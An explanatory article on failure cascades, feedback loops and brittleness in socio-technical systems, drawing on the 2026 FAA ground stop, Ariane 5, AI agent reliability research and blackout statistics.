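# Failure cascades and positive feedback in socio-technical systems built on general-purpose automated tools

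## What is a failure cascade, and what is positive feedback?

A failure cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one part of a system makes other parts more likely to fail. Positive feedback is a loop in which a change causes further change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Engineers and social scientists use both ideas to explain how a small disturbance can lead to a large loss. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

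Both ideas apply to socio-technical systems, such as hospitals and air traffic control services, in which people, organisations, rules and machines together produce a result. Many of these systems now depend on general-purpose tools, which suppliers sell without one fixed task, leaving users to decide what to do with them. Examples include spreadsheets, rented cloud servers and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which people use for anything from translation to programming. Because suppliers cannot foresee every use, people will probably use a general-purpose tool in conditions where nobody has tried it before.

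An accident in US air traffic control in November 2026 illustrates most of these ideas and shows how hard it can be to decide which of them applies. AI had no known part in the accident.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since 11 September 2001. The fault was in the network that carries radar data and radio traffic between remote sites and control centres, which the defence contractor L3Harris runs for the FAA. Parts of that network still use copper lines and reserve a time slot for each signal, whereas newer networks send data in packets. Telephone companies are withdrawing the older service (Military Aerospace, *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?*, 2026),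 so the FAA must connect old equipment to new while keeping both running.

At a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, an L3Harris technician was installing a device from Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that translates between circuit and packet networks. Most accounts call it a router, a machine that directs network traffic, but HPE's chief executive prefers "circuit to packet platform", according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. The technician had tried to install it on 21 October and given up. He had trouble again on 13 November because the primary fibre-optic line had a fault he did not know about. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the technician "ultimately forced it through", according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator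 says*. A flood of signalling then spread from a backup copper line across the network.

Older equipment became unstable as the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The trouble began around 3:30 pm Eastern time, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 pm and allowed them again at 8:15 pm, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and at several approach facilities nearer to airports. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers used them to land nearly 3,500 aircraft that were in the air when the stop began, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded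 flights nationwide*. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar station in Amarillo, Texas.

More than 18,000 cancellations followed over three days, and the disruption affected over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November alone and cautioned that some had causes other than the router.

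Suspicion first fell on SMART, an $875 million AI system for predicting congestion, which the FAA had extended to all 22 centres three days before the ground stop (Boston 25 News, *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*). SMART's recommendations pass through the FAA's command center to controllers, who make the decisions. The FAA, the Transportation Department and the developer, Air Space Intelligence, all denied any link (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). All three have an interest in denying it, but the companies that supplied and ran the network had good reason to welcome another explanation, and their accounts also concern routers.

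### Rival accounts of the cause

Nobody disputes that a flood of messages overwhelmed older equipment, but the parties disagree about what was wrong at El Dorado. Bedford described a bad installation on a flawed line. A day later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, which also reports Bedford's account. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software modification. According to Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress*, HPE had received no such request and said its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

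People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, for *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, that the request had in fact gone to Cisco, which made the older routers. The newspaper also saw Cisco's postmortem. According to Cisco, L3Harris had placed Juniper devices at the edge of the network with a certain broadcasting feature switched on, although devices with that feature belong nearer the centre, and had then been slow to notice the instability. A second-hand summary, Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*, adds that the feature was on by default and served no purpose there. If that is right, the installer may never have touched the setting, even though HPE's phrase "configured by the installer" covers it.

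"Incompatible" and "misconfigured" conflict less than the parties suggest, because both describe two devices that work together under some settings and flood the network under others. The parties still disagree over who should have known about the problem, and money is at stake. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in fiscal 2026, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to overhaul air traffic control.

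The FAA's analysis was still preliminary at the start of December. On 2 December, according to MeriTalk, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight of it. He complained that the company was withholding its logs from the day of the failure; L3Harris answered that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the agency has meanwhile switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other Juniper devices and suspended further installations.

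### Faults, failures and the tested range

A fault is a defect or wrong state in one part, whether or not it has consequences. A failure is the loss of a function that a part or the whole system was supposed to perform. The damaged fibre line was a fault, and in October it led to nothing worse than an abandoned installation. The failure came when the network stopped carrying radar and radio signals reliably. Most faults in this network don't lead to such a failure. Bedford testified that the system "breaks every day" somewhere in the country, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, but its spare connections often keep these faults from affecting air travel.

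The distinction also clarifies HPE's defence. A device can do exactly what its settings prescribe, and so not fail, while those settings are a fault in the surrounding network. The device is a general-purpose tool only in a modest sense. Buyers choose where to install it and which functions it runs, but it only carries communications, and a language model has a far wider range of uses.

A tool's tested range is the set of tasks and conditions for which there is evidence that it works. L3Harris points to years of testing, and officials say that technicians had installed the same Juniper devices at least 68 times without trouble. If each installation was an independent trial under the same conditions, 68 successes in a row would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 4.3% (the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^68 falls to 0.05). The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers,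 so even a fault that affects one installation in a thousand would probably occur at least once.

The assumption of equal conditions is the weaker part. El Dorado combined a defective primary line, a copper backup and a broadcasting function at the network's edge, and no published account describes an earlier site with the same combination. Federal officials pressed L3Harris on whether it had fully vetted that setup and, according to people familiar with the call, felt that they were not getting straight answers. The setup therefore seems to have been "outside the tested range", but only the test records can confirm this.

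### Cascade or common cause

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a defect or meet the same condition, without one causing the next. For example, a power cut can stop the clocks in every room. Common-cause failures need a different remedy from cascades, because barriers between parts can stop a cascade but would not keep the clocks running if they all draw on the same supply.

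The ground stop has elements of both. Trouble spread from El Dorado to the older routers, and from those routers to the control centres, which is a cascade. But no account describes one of the 17 centres bringing down another. They lost reliable signals together because they depended on the same network. Controllers reported interruptions on both primary and backup lines, which suggests that the backup lines depended on it too.

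Amarillo is harder to classify. L3Harris had replaced equipment there about three weeks earlier, and it began to flood the network only when the El Dorado device came on. El Dorado's traffic may have set it off, which would make Amarillo a further step in the cascade. Or both devices may have had the same unsuitable setting and met the same disturbance. The FAA's precaution with some 60 similar devices implies that they had the function too, but officials named only two sites as sources of the flood, so the setting alone was evidently not enough to cause it. The published accounts of the December hearings do not explain what else made the Amarillo device flood the network.

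### Feedback, positive and negative

In feedback, the effects of a change travel along a closed path back to where the change began. Negative feedback counteracts the change. A thermostat, for example, cuts the heating as a room warms. Positive feedback reinforces the change. The terms describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. Blood clotting relies on positive feedback, since platelets that stick to a wound release substances that attract more platelets, which closes the gap quickly.

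The systematic study of such amplifying loops owes much to Magoroh Maruyama's "The Second Cybernetics", published in *American Scientist* in 1963. Cybernetics, the science of control and communication, had concentrated on processes that counteract deviations, and Maruyama turned to those that amplify them. In one of his examples, a farmer settles by chance at some spot on a uniform plain. Others join him, a shop opens to serve them, and the shop attracts more settlers until a city forms. No feature of the plain explains why the city is there, because the explanation lies in the process of growth and hardly at all in the accident that started it.

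Maruyama also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart. A link is positive if a rise in the first quantity raises the second, and negative if it lowers it. A loop with an odd number of negative links counteracts change, and one with an even number (or none) amplifies it. In a growing city, more people produce more rubbish, which leads to more bacteria and disease, and disease reduces the population. This loop has one negative link, so it restrains growth. But more people may also bring modernisation and better sanitation. Sanitation reduces disease, and disease reduces population, so this loop has two negative links and amplifies growth. Whether a disturbance in an amplifying loop grows or fades depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance.

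A cascade does not need such a loop. In a row of dominoes, each piece knocks over the next and nothing returns to the first. Bedford describes the ground stop this way, with trouble spreading outwards from El Dorado. Messages that merely travel in a circle are a constant load, so Duffy's "loop of data" was positive feedback only if each round produced more messages than the last. This can happen in a network in at least two ways. Routers may copy a broadcast message to several neighbours, some of which send copies back, or an overloaded router may drop connections, which the devices at the other end may then retry. Cisco's remarks about a broadcasting feature fit the first explanation and the FAA's count of "connection attempts" fits the second, though neither is proof.

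Positive feedback is a plausible but unproven label here. A minute-by-minute record of traffic would help, because early growth by a roughly constant factor would suggest a loop, while a flood at full strength from the moment of switching on would suggest simple overload. The FAA's published figure is a single rate, so it can't distinguish the two. The recovery is also consistent with both, since blocking El Dorado and Amarillo would have stopped either a one-way flood or a loop that ran through those sites.

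Negative feedback is easier to find, because the ground stop was an example of it. As radar and radio became unreliable, the FAA held back flights that would depend on them, which reduced the load on the remaining channels. But the stop left aircraft and crews in the wrong places at the end of the day, and airlines spent much of the weekend moving them back.

### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of how work at a remote radio site can disturb flights across a continent. He classified systems by the complexity of their interactions and by how tightly their parts are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, parts affect one another in an expected and visible order. In a complex system, they also interact in ways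 that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A connection is tightly coupled when it has so little delay or spare capacity that trouble passes on before anyone can intervene.

The dimensions are independent. Perrow placed dams among the linear, tightly coupled systems and universities among the complex, loosely coupled ones. He was most concerned about systems such as nuclear plants, which are both complex and tightly coupled. In these systems, several small faults can combine in a way that nobody expected, and the result spreads faster than people can understand it. Perrow regarded such accidents as a normal property of these systems, but other researchers who study organisations disagree.

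The November case is a good example of complexity. Duffy's department had thought El Dorado had "limited to no impact" on national airspace, so the work could go ahead on a busy Friday afternoon. Bedford called the weakness "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

Coupling varied across the system. The network was tightly coupled: the ground stop came less than half an hour after the first trouble, but hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace the disturbance to El Dorado. Poor monitoring made matters worse, as it had in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic. An FAA report found that the system that should have warned engineers of overloaded routers had failed then. Departures were much more loosely coupled. Aircraft can wait at the gate safely, though at considerable cost, and this gave technicians more than four hours to find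 and block the source.

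## Why can a general-purpose tool fail completely on some tasks?

Even the routers in the November ground stop, which did only one job, seem to have encountered a combination of conditions that nobody had tested. General-purpose tools are harder to test. An engineer can test a lift against a specification of what it must do and under which conditions, such as how many passengers it must carry, how fast it must travel and when its doors must stay shut. Nobody can write a complete specification for a spreadsheet or a language model, because customers keep finding new uses for it. Suppliers and buyers can only test a sample of uses, and good results on that sample may be weak evidence about other tasks.

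How well a test score predicts a tool's performance for a particular user depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that tasks of type *k* make up a share *p*ₖ of a test, and that the tool gets a fraction *e*ₖ of them wrong. Its error rate on the test is Σ *p*ₖ*e*ₖ. A user whose work has different shares, *q*ₖ, will see an error rate of Σ *q*ₖ*e*ₖ. If the tool always fails on one type of task, which makes up 1% of the test, and is perfect on the rest, it will score 99%, but it will fail every time for someone who does only that type of work. If the test leaves that type out, the score contains no information about how the tool performs on it.

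Employers can judge applicants fairly well on a few tasks because human abilities tend to go together. A person who can summarise a contract can almost certainly count its clauses. Software may be able to do one but not the other, so a buyer needs separate evidence of each ability.

Even narrow tools cannot be tested exhaustively. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the example of TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision. By one estimate, it has 10⁴⁰ possible states, so a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to check them all.

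### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Outside its tested range, a tool may get worse gradually or fail suddenly. An old torch dims as its battery runs down. Many newer torches have a circuit that holds the beam steady until the battery can no longer supply it, and then the light goes out. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls the second pattern brittleness, a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" once events push a system past its boundaries. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond the usual limits by finding new resources and changing priorities, as hospital emergency departments do after a mass-casualty accident. The boundary may be sharp or blurred, and it can move, so the people in charge are often wrong about where it lies.

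The torch also illustrates a trade-off between high performance and gradual failure. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh use the contrast between brittle and ductile materials to compare a system that performs very well before a steep drop with one that performs less well but declines gradually. A buyer who compares the two only on ordinary work will choose the brittle system because it performs better there.

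Gradual decline also gives users a warning. If a translation program's sentences become clumsier as the subject becomes more obscure, readers know when to be careful. Language models often give no such warning, because their prose can stay fluent even after the content has become wrong.

People can also hide a tool's brittleness. In the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that automated systems are more brittle than their owners realise, but break down less often than they otherwise would because staff adapt to fill the gaps. A good operating record therefore reflects both the tool and its users, and an organisation that cuts staff because of that record may lose the adaptations that helped produce it.

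### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. The cause was software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the chain of events in detail.

Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure its orientation and movement. Both ran software carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of this software aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the crew had to stop the countdown in its last seconds, they could resume without spending 45 minutes or more realigning the sensors. Crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did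 not need it, but the project kept it so that both launchers would have the same software.

The alignment software calculated horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. It stored the value as a 64-bit floating-point number, which has an enormous range, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value never came near that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

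The error occurred first in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. By then the active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the launcher turned so sharply into the airflow that it broke up. The alignment software would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

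A spare unit protects against random hardware faults. If each of two units has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight, both will fail about once in a million flights. But if one unusual input stops both units, the spare adds no protection against it, and the chance of losing both is the chance of meeting that input. This is a common-cause failure, and the same reasoning applies when many organisations rely on copies of one tool.

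The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause such an error and protected four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

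Testing missed the fault because nobody tested the unit with the accelerations of an Ariane 5 flight. The supplier had tested it rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was likely to encounter. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the real units, in part because the project considered the units already qualified. When investigators later ran the actual software with the actual trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

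Commentators disagree about what kind of error this was. The Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors in the software. *The Ariane Flight Failure* blames an earlier failure to establish what the new launcher required of its computers. *Put it in the contract* calls it a reuse error, because programmers need not check for a condition they have proved can't arise. This last reading is the most useful one for general-purpose tools. The assumption about velocity was reasonable for Ariane 4, but it was not passed on with the code. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of the limits its design imposes, which would have exposed the mismatch. Ariane needed such a statement for one unit and one new launcher, whereas a general-purpose tool is reused in this way for every new task, usually by someone who does not know what its makers assumed.

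### Software that does what its designers intended

The two units shut down exactly as their specification required. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson finds that in almost all the software-related aerospace accidents she knows of, the program likewise did what its designers intended, but the intended behaviour was unsafe in the system around it. She would not say that the software failed, although the launcher lost a function it needed.

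NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, was probably another case. Engineers knew that the sensors in its legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this, so the program most likely treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. A test against those requirements would have missed the error, because such tests check only whether a program meets its requirements, not whether the requirements are right.

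The Ariane software was safe in one launcher and destroyed another, so its safety can't have depended on the code alone. This supports Leveson's main conclusion, but she may overstate it in her column for Communications of the ACM, where she writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her own survey of spacecraft includes a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999 after an engineer entered a wrong constant, which looks like an ordinary slip that nobody caught.

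When people use a language model, the only requirement is often the sentence or two they write. If a nurse asks for a shorter version of a leaflet, the model can cut a dosage warning and still do what she asked.

### Distribution shift and underspecification

The Ariane partners had at least agreed on their assumption about velocity, although the source code gave no reason for it. In machine learning, developers may never notice the assumptions a model depends on, because training adjusts the model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Many of the resulting assumptions exist only as regularities in those examples. Developers then usually test the model on more examples from the same source. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test data and the data the model receives in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of shift, which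 a spam filter can illustrate.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, while the right answer for any given input stays the same | A firm starts to receive mail in Portuguese |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same | Spam rises from a tenth of all mail to more than half |
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input | Staff start to want newsletters that they used to discard |
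| Adversarial shift | The inputs, because an opponent chooses them to cause errors | Spammers misspell words to get past the filter |

The two problems need different remedies. Portuguese examples would help with the first, but more old mail would not help with the second, because the staff have since changed their minds about newsletters. The Ariane 5 failure resembles covariate shift, because the unit had the same job but met unfamiliar velocities. People who use a language model seldom know what was in its training data, so they may be unable to tell whether a shift has occurred.

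A model's test score might not show how well it would cope with conditions that differ from the test. Alexander D'Amour and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The models in a group scored almost alike on an ordinary test but diverged in other conditions, such as on retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

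A general-purpose tool can fail completely on some tasks because many different rules can fit the same training examples. Suppose one model recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Both will do well on pictures of farms, but only the first will recognise a cow on a beach. Training on farm pictures does not determine which rule a model learns, and testing on more of them does not reveal it. A supplier can therefore retrain a model, get the same score as before and deliver a product that behaves differently for some customers. Buyers can partly protect themselves by testing under the conditions they expect to meet, but these tests can miss failures in conditions they did not anticipate.

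### Uneven ability

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how AI's uneven ability can affect people's work. The "jagged frontier" is the irregular line between tasks that AI handles well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does not handle well. The study began as a working paper and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) from Harvard's D3 Institute.

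The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it. One task, with 18 parts, was to develop a product and bring it to market. The other was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail, because the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with material from interviews.

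On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the results, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it, an average drop of 19 percentage points. The consultants with AI did worse, presumably because they trusted it on a task that looked like the rest of their work.

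The size of the drop does not show how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose a case that the model would get wrong. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and later models may well solve that case. The experiment is better evidence about people, who did not reliably notice when a task was beyond the tool.

Newer models are far more accurate on average, but their results remain uneven in another way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which take actions through software tools over several steps. The agents ran on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 general tasks, such as web research, from the GAIA collection and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, trying each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions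 and introduced technical faults.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. One component of reliability, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four attempts out of five.

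If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 80%, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. A developer who demonstrates the best attempt will therefore think much better of the agent than a customer who needs every attempt to work. Small trials make this worse, because even five successes in a row rule out only success rates below about 55% at 95% confidence.

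Rabanser and colleagues also found that most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" could therefore fail when a customer writes "end my plan", and neither the customer nor the company would have reason to suspect this.

An agent's stated confidence is of limited help in deciding which of its answers to check. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rates more closely than before. But if an agent succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and users still can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. On the GAIA benchmark, agents have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent have become worse.

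These results come from two collections of tasks, with one agent setup for each. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later ones may do better. Errors in the tests also cause some of the apparent weakness. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and agents' confidence looked considerably more accurate when the study excluded them.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms?

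In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology replies to an international report on AI safety that concentrated on technical remedies. He builds on Leveson's principle that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and their working rules. He argues that we can therefore say what "safe" means only for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so nobody can show that the model by itself is safe.

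Dobbe also makes a practical argument, which Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding functions and then patches for the problems those functions cause. Eventually nobody fully understands what the software should and shouldn't do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because their own developers can't fully explain how they work and are far removed from the doctors or engineers who know the setting. He would prefer simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

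There is good evidence that breadth can protect a model from failure. A model trained on many kinds of data will encounter fewer situations unlike those in its training. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It equalled an older, specialised network on a standard test of object recognition and did far better on sketches and unusual photographs of the same objects. Alex Fang and colleagues later traced most of this robustness to the variety of the training pictures.

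CLIP read handwritten digits less accurately than a very simple statistical method, and its developers suggested that its training data contained almost no similar images. Broad training had greatly extended the range of tasks CLIP could handle, but gaps remained. This fits the view in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that a larger narrow system may be brittle in fewer places, or less visibly. Having fewer gaps is an improvement, but people may also stop looking for the ones that remain.

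A better reply is that if safety depends on the use, as Dobbe argues, then a general-purpose tool can be safe in a use with suitable limits, just as the Ariane software was safe on Ariane 4. Dobbe similarly points out that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but airlines can update them with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes. The contradiction therefore applies to a model that is supposed to be safe for every purpose. When Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers only "in some ways, yes".

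An airline could, for example, let an agent discuss refunds in ordinary language while a conventional program rejects any payment larger than the fare. The agent may still give a customer bad advice, but it cannot make a huge payment. Where the stakes are high, much of the case for safety has to rest on limits like this, because testing alone can't practically show that catastrophic errors are rare enough. The US aviation target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it this way would take about three billion hours without such an error.

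The limits must also cover everything around the model. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a hypothetical employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about late nights and deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the passing complaint leads to a formal report. Each component might still pass its own test. Because a supplier can replace the model with a version that scores the same but behaves differently, evidence supporting a limited use may no longer apply after the next update.

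Dobbe's remaining argument is that simpler tools are preferable, and whether that holds depends on the job. A hospital has no reason to calculate doses with a language model when a short program can do it and an engineer can check every line. An airline that wants to answer any question a passenger might type has no such program available, so its realistic options are a general-purpose model used within limits or a person at a desk.

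## When does a small fault grow, and when does it die out?

Two booksellers on Amazon provided an unusually clear example of loop gain in 2011, because their prices were public and the loop ran for more than a week without outside interference.

The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept checking the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

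0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, prices double about every three days. The day after the discovery, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same gain give about $23.7 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Both rules had a plausible purpose. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, while bordeebook had none and would have to buy profnath's if a customer ordered. If its rival's price had been fixed, either program would have settled at a sensible price. The gain depended on both programs, so testing one against fixed prices would not have revealed it. A simple upper limit on either price would have stopped the growth.

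On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price had climbed back to $237.19 by 23 April. Four full rounds of repricing would have raised it to about $349, so the feedback loop may have changed somewhat, but resetting the price had not removed the loop.

### The threshold at one

Suppose that a disturbance of size 1 returns after one trip round a loop as a further disturbance of size *g*, then *g*², and so on. The total is *S* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + … Everything after the first term is *g* times the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + *gS*, which gives

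*S* = 1/(1 − *g*), if *g* is below 1.

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original disturbance, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. At a gain of exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

The formula also shows that reducing the gain helps most when the gain is close to the threshold of 1. Reducing it from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the total damage by 90%, while the same reduction from 0.50 to 0.41 cuts it by only about 15%. Disturbances also last longer near the threshold. With a gain of 0.5 they halve each round, but with a gain of 0.99 they take 69 rounds to halve, so unusually slow recovery from small troubles can be a warning that the gain is near 1.

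No real feedback loop keeps its gain above 1 forever. Growth ends when the system runs out of parts that can fail or when somebody intervenes, as profnath eventually did.

### When faults spread by chance

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, but many faults spread partly by chance. A broken power line may overload two others on a hot afternoon and none on a cool morning. Mathematicians model this as a branching process, in which each failure independently causes a random number of further failures. The average number of further failures per failure corresponds to the gain.

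Suppose the average is 1.1 and the number follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events. A third of first failures will then cause no others, since e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33. Let *s* be the probability that a cascade never dies out. A cascade continues for ever only if at least one of the failures it directly causes starts a line that continues for ever. The number of such lines has a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1*s*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.1*s*). Hence

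*s* = 1 − e^(−1.1*s*),

and the solution above zero is about 0.176. In an idealised system with unlimited parts, about 18% of cascades never die out, and the other 82% stop by themselves.

| Average number of failures each failure causes | Average total failures | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance of never dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 2 in 100 billion | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 0 |
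| 1.0 | No limit | 8% | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 19% | 18% |

Operators can therefore easily mistake a system above the threshold for a safe one. If each fault causes an average of 1.1 further faults, five faults in a row would all die out 38% of the time. Thirty would do so only about 0.3% of the time, so a long record is much better evidence of safety. But that evidence applies only to the conditions at the time, and the gain can rise with the load.

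### Why large blackouts are not rarer

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collects evidence that very large blackouts are much more likely than they would be if failures were independent. For a very general class of branching processes at the threshold, the probability of a cascade with exactly *r* failures is roughly proportional to *r*^(−1.5), a power law. A cascade of at least 10,000 failures is then only about a tenth as likely as one of at least 100. Below the threshold, the probability follows the same curve for small cascades and then falls exponentially for larger ones.

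In records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, the frequency of blackouts falls with size roughly as a power law, with exponents between −1.3 and −2.0. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size, an exponent of −2 means that each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the expected cost. With an exponent nearer to −1.5, most of the expected cost comes from the largest blackouts.

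Dobson and colleagues showed how load affects the gain using a model of 1,000 identical components that fail when their load exceeds 1. Each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every component. When the average load is 0.8, with starting loads spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, about one of the 1,000 components is within 0.0004 of its limit, so each failure causes about one more. At an average load of 0.6, the components have more spare capacity, and each failure causes about 0.5 more on average. At 0.9 they have less, so each failure causes about two more, and the probability that all 1,000 fail is 80%.

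Dobson and colleagues suggest that two slow processes keep a power grid near the threshold where a cascade can spread. Growing demand uses up spare capacity, and blackouts prompt utilities to add more. This negative feedback acts over years, while a cascade takes minutes or hours. In their simulation, the average loading of the lines settled at about 70%. When they prevented small outages, the simulated grid eventually settled into a state with more large ones. They compare this to putting out small forest fires, which lets brush accumulate for a bigger fire.

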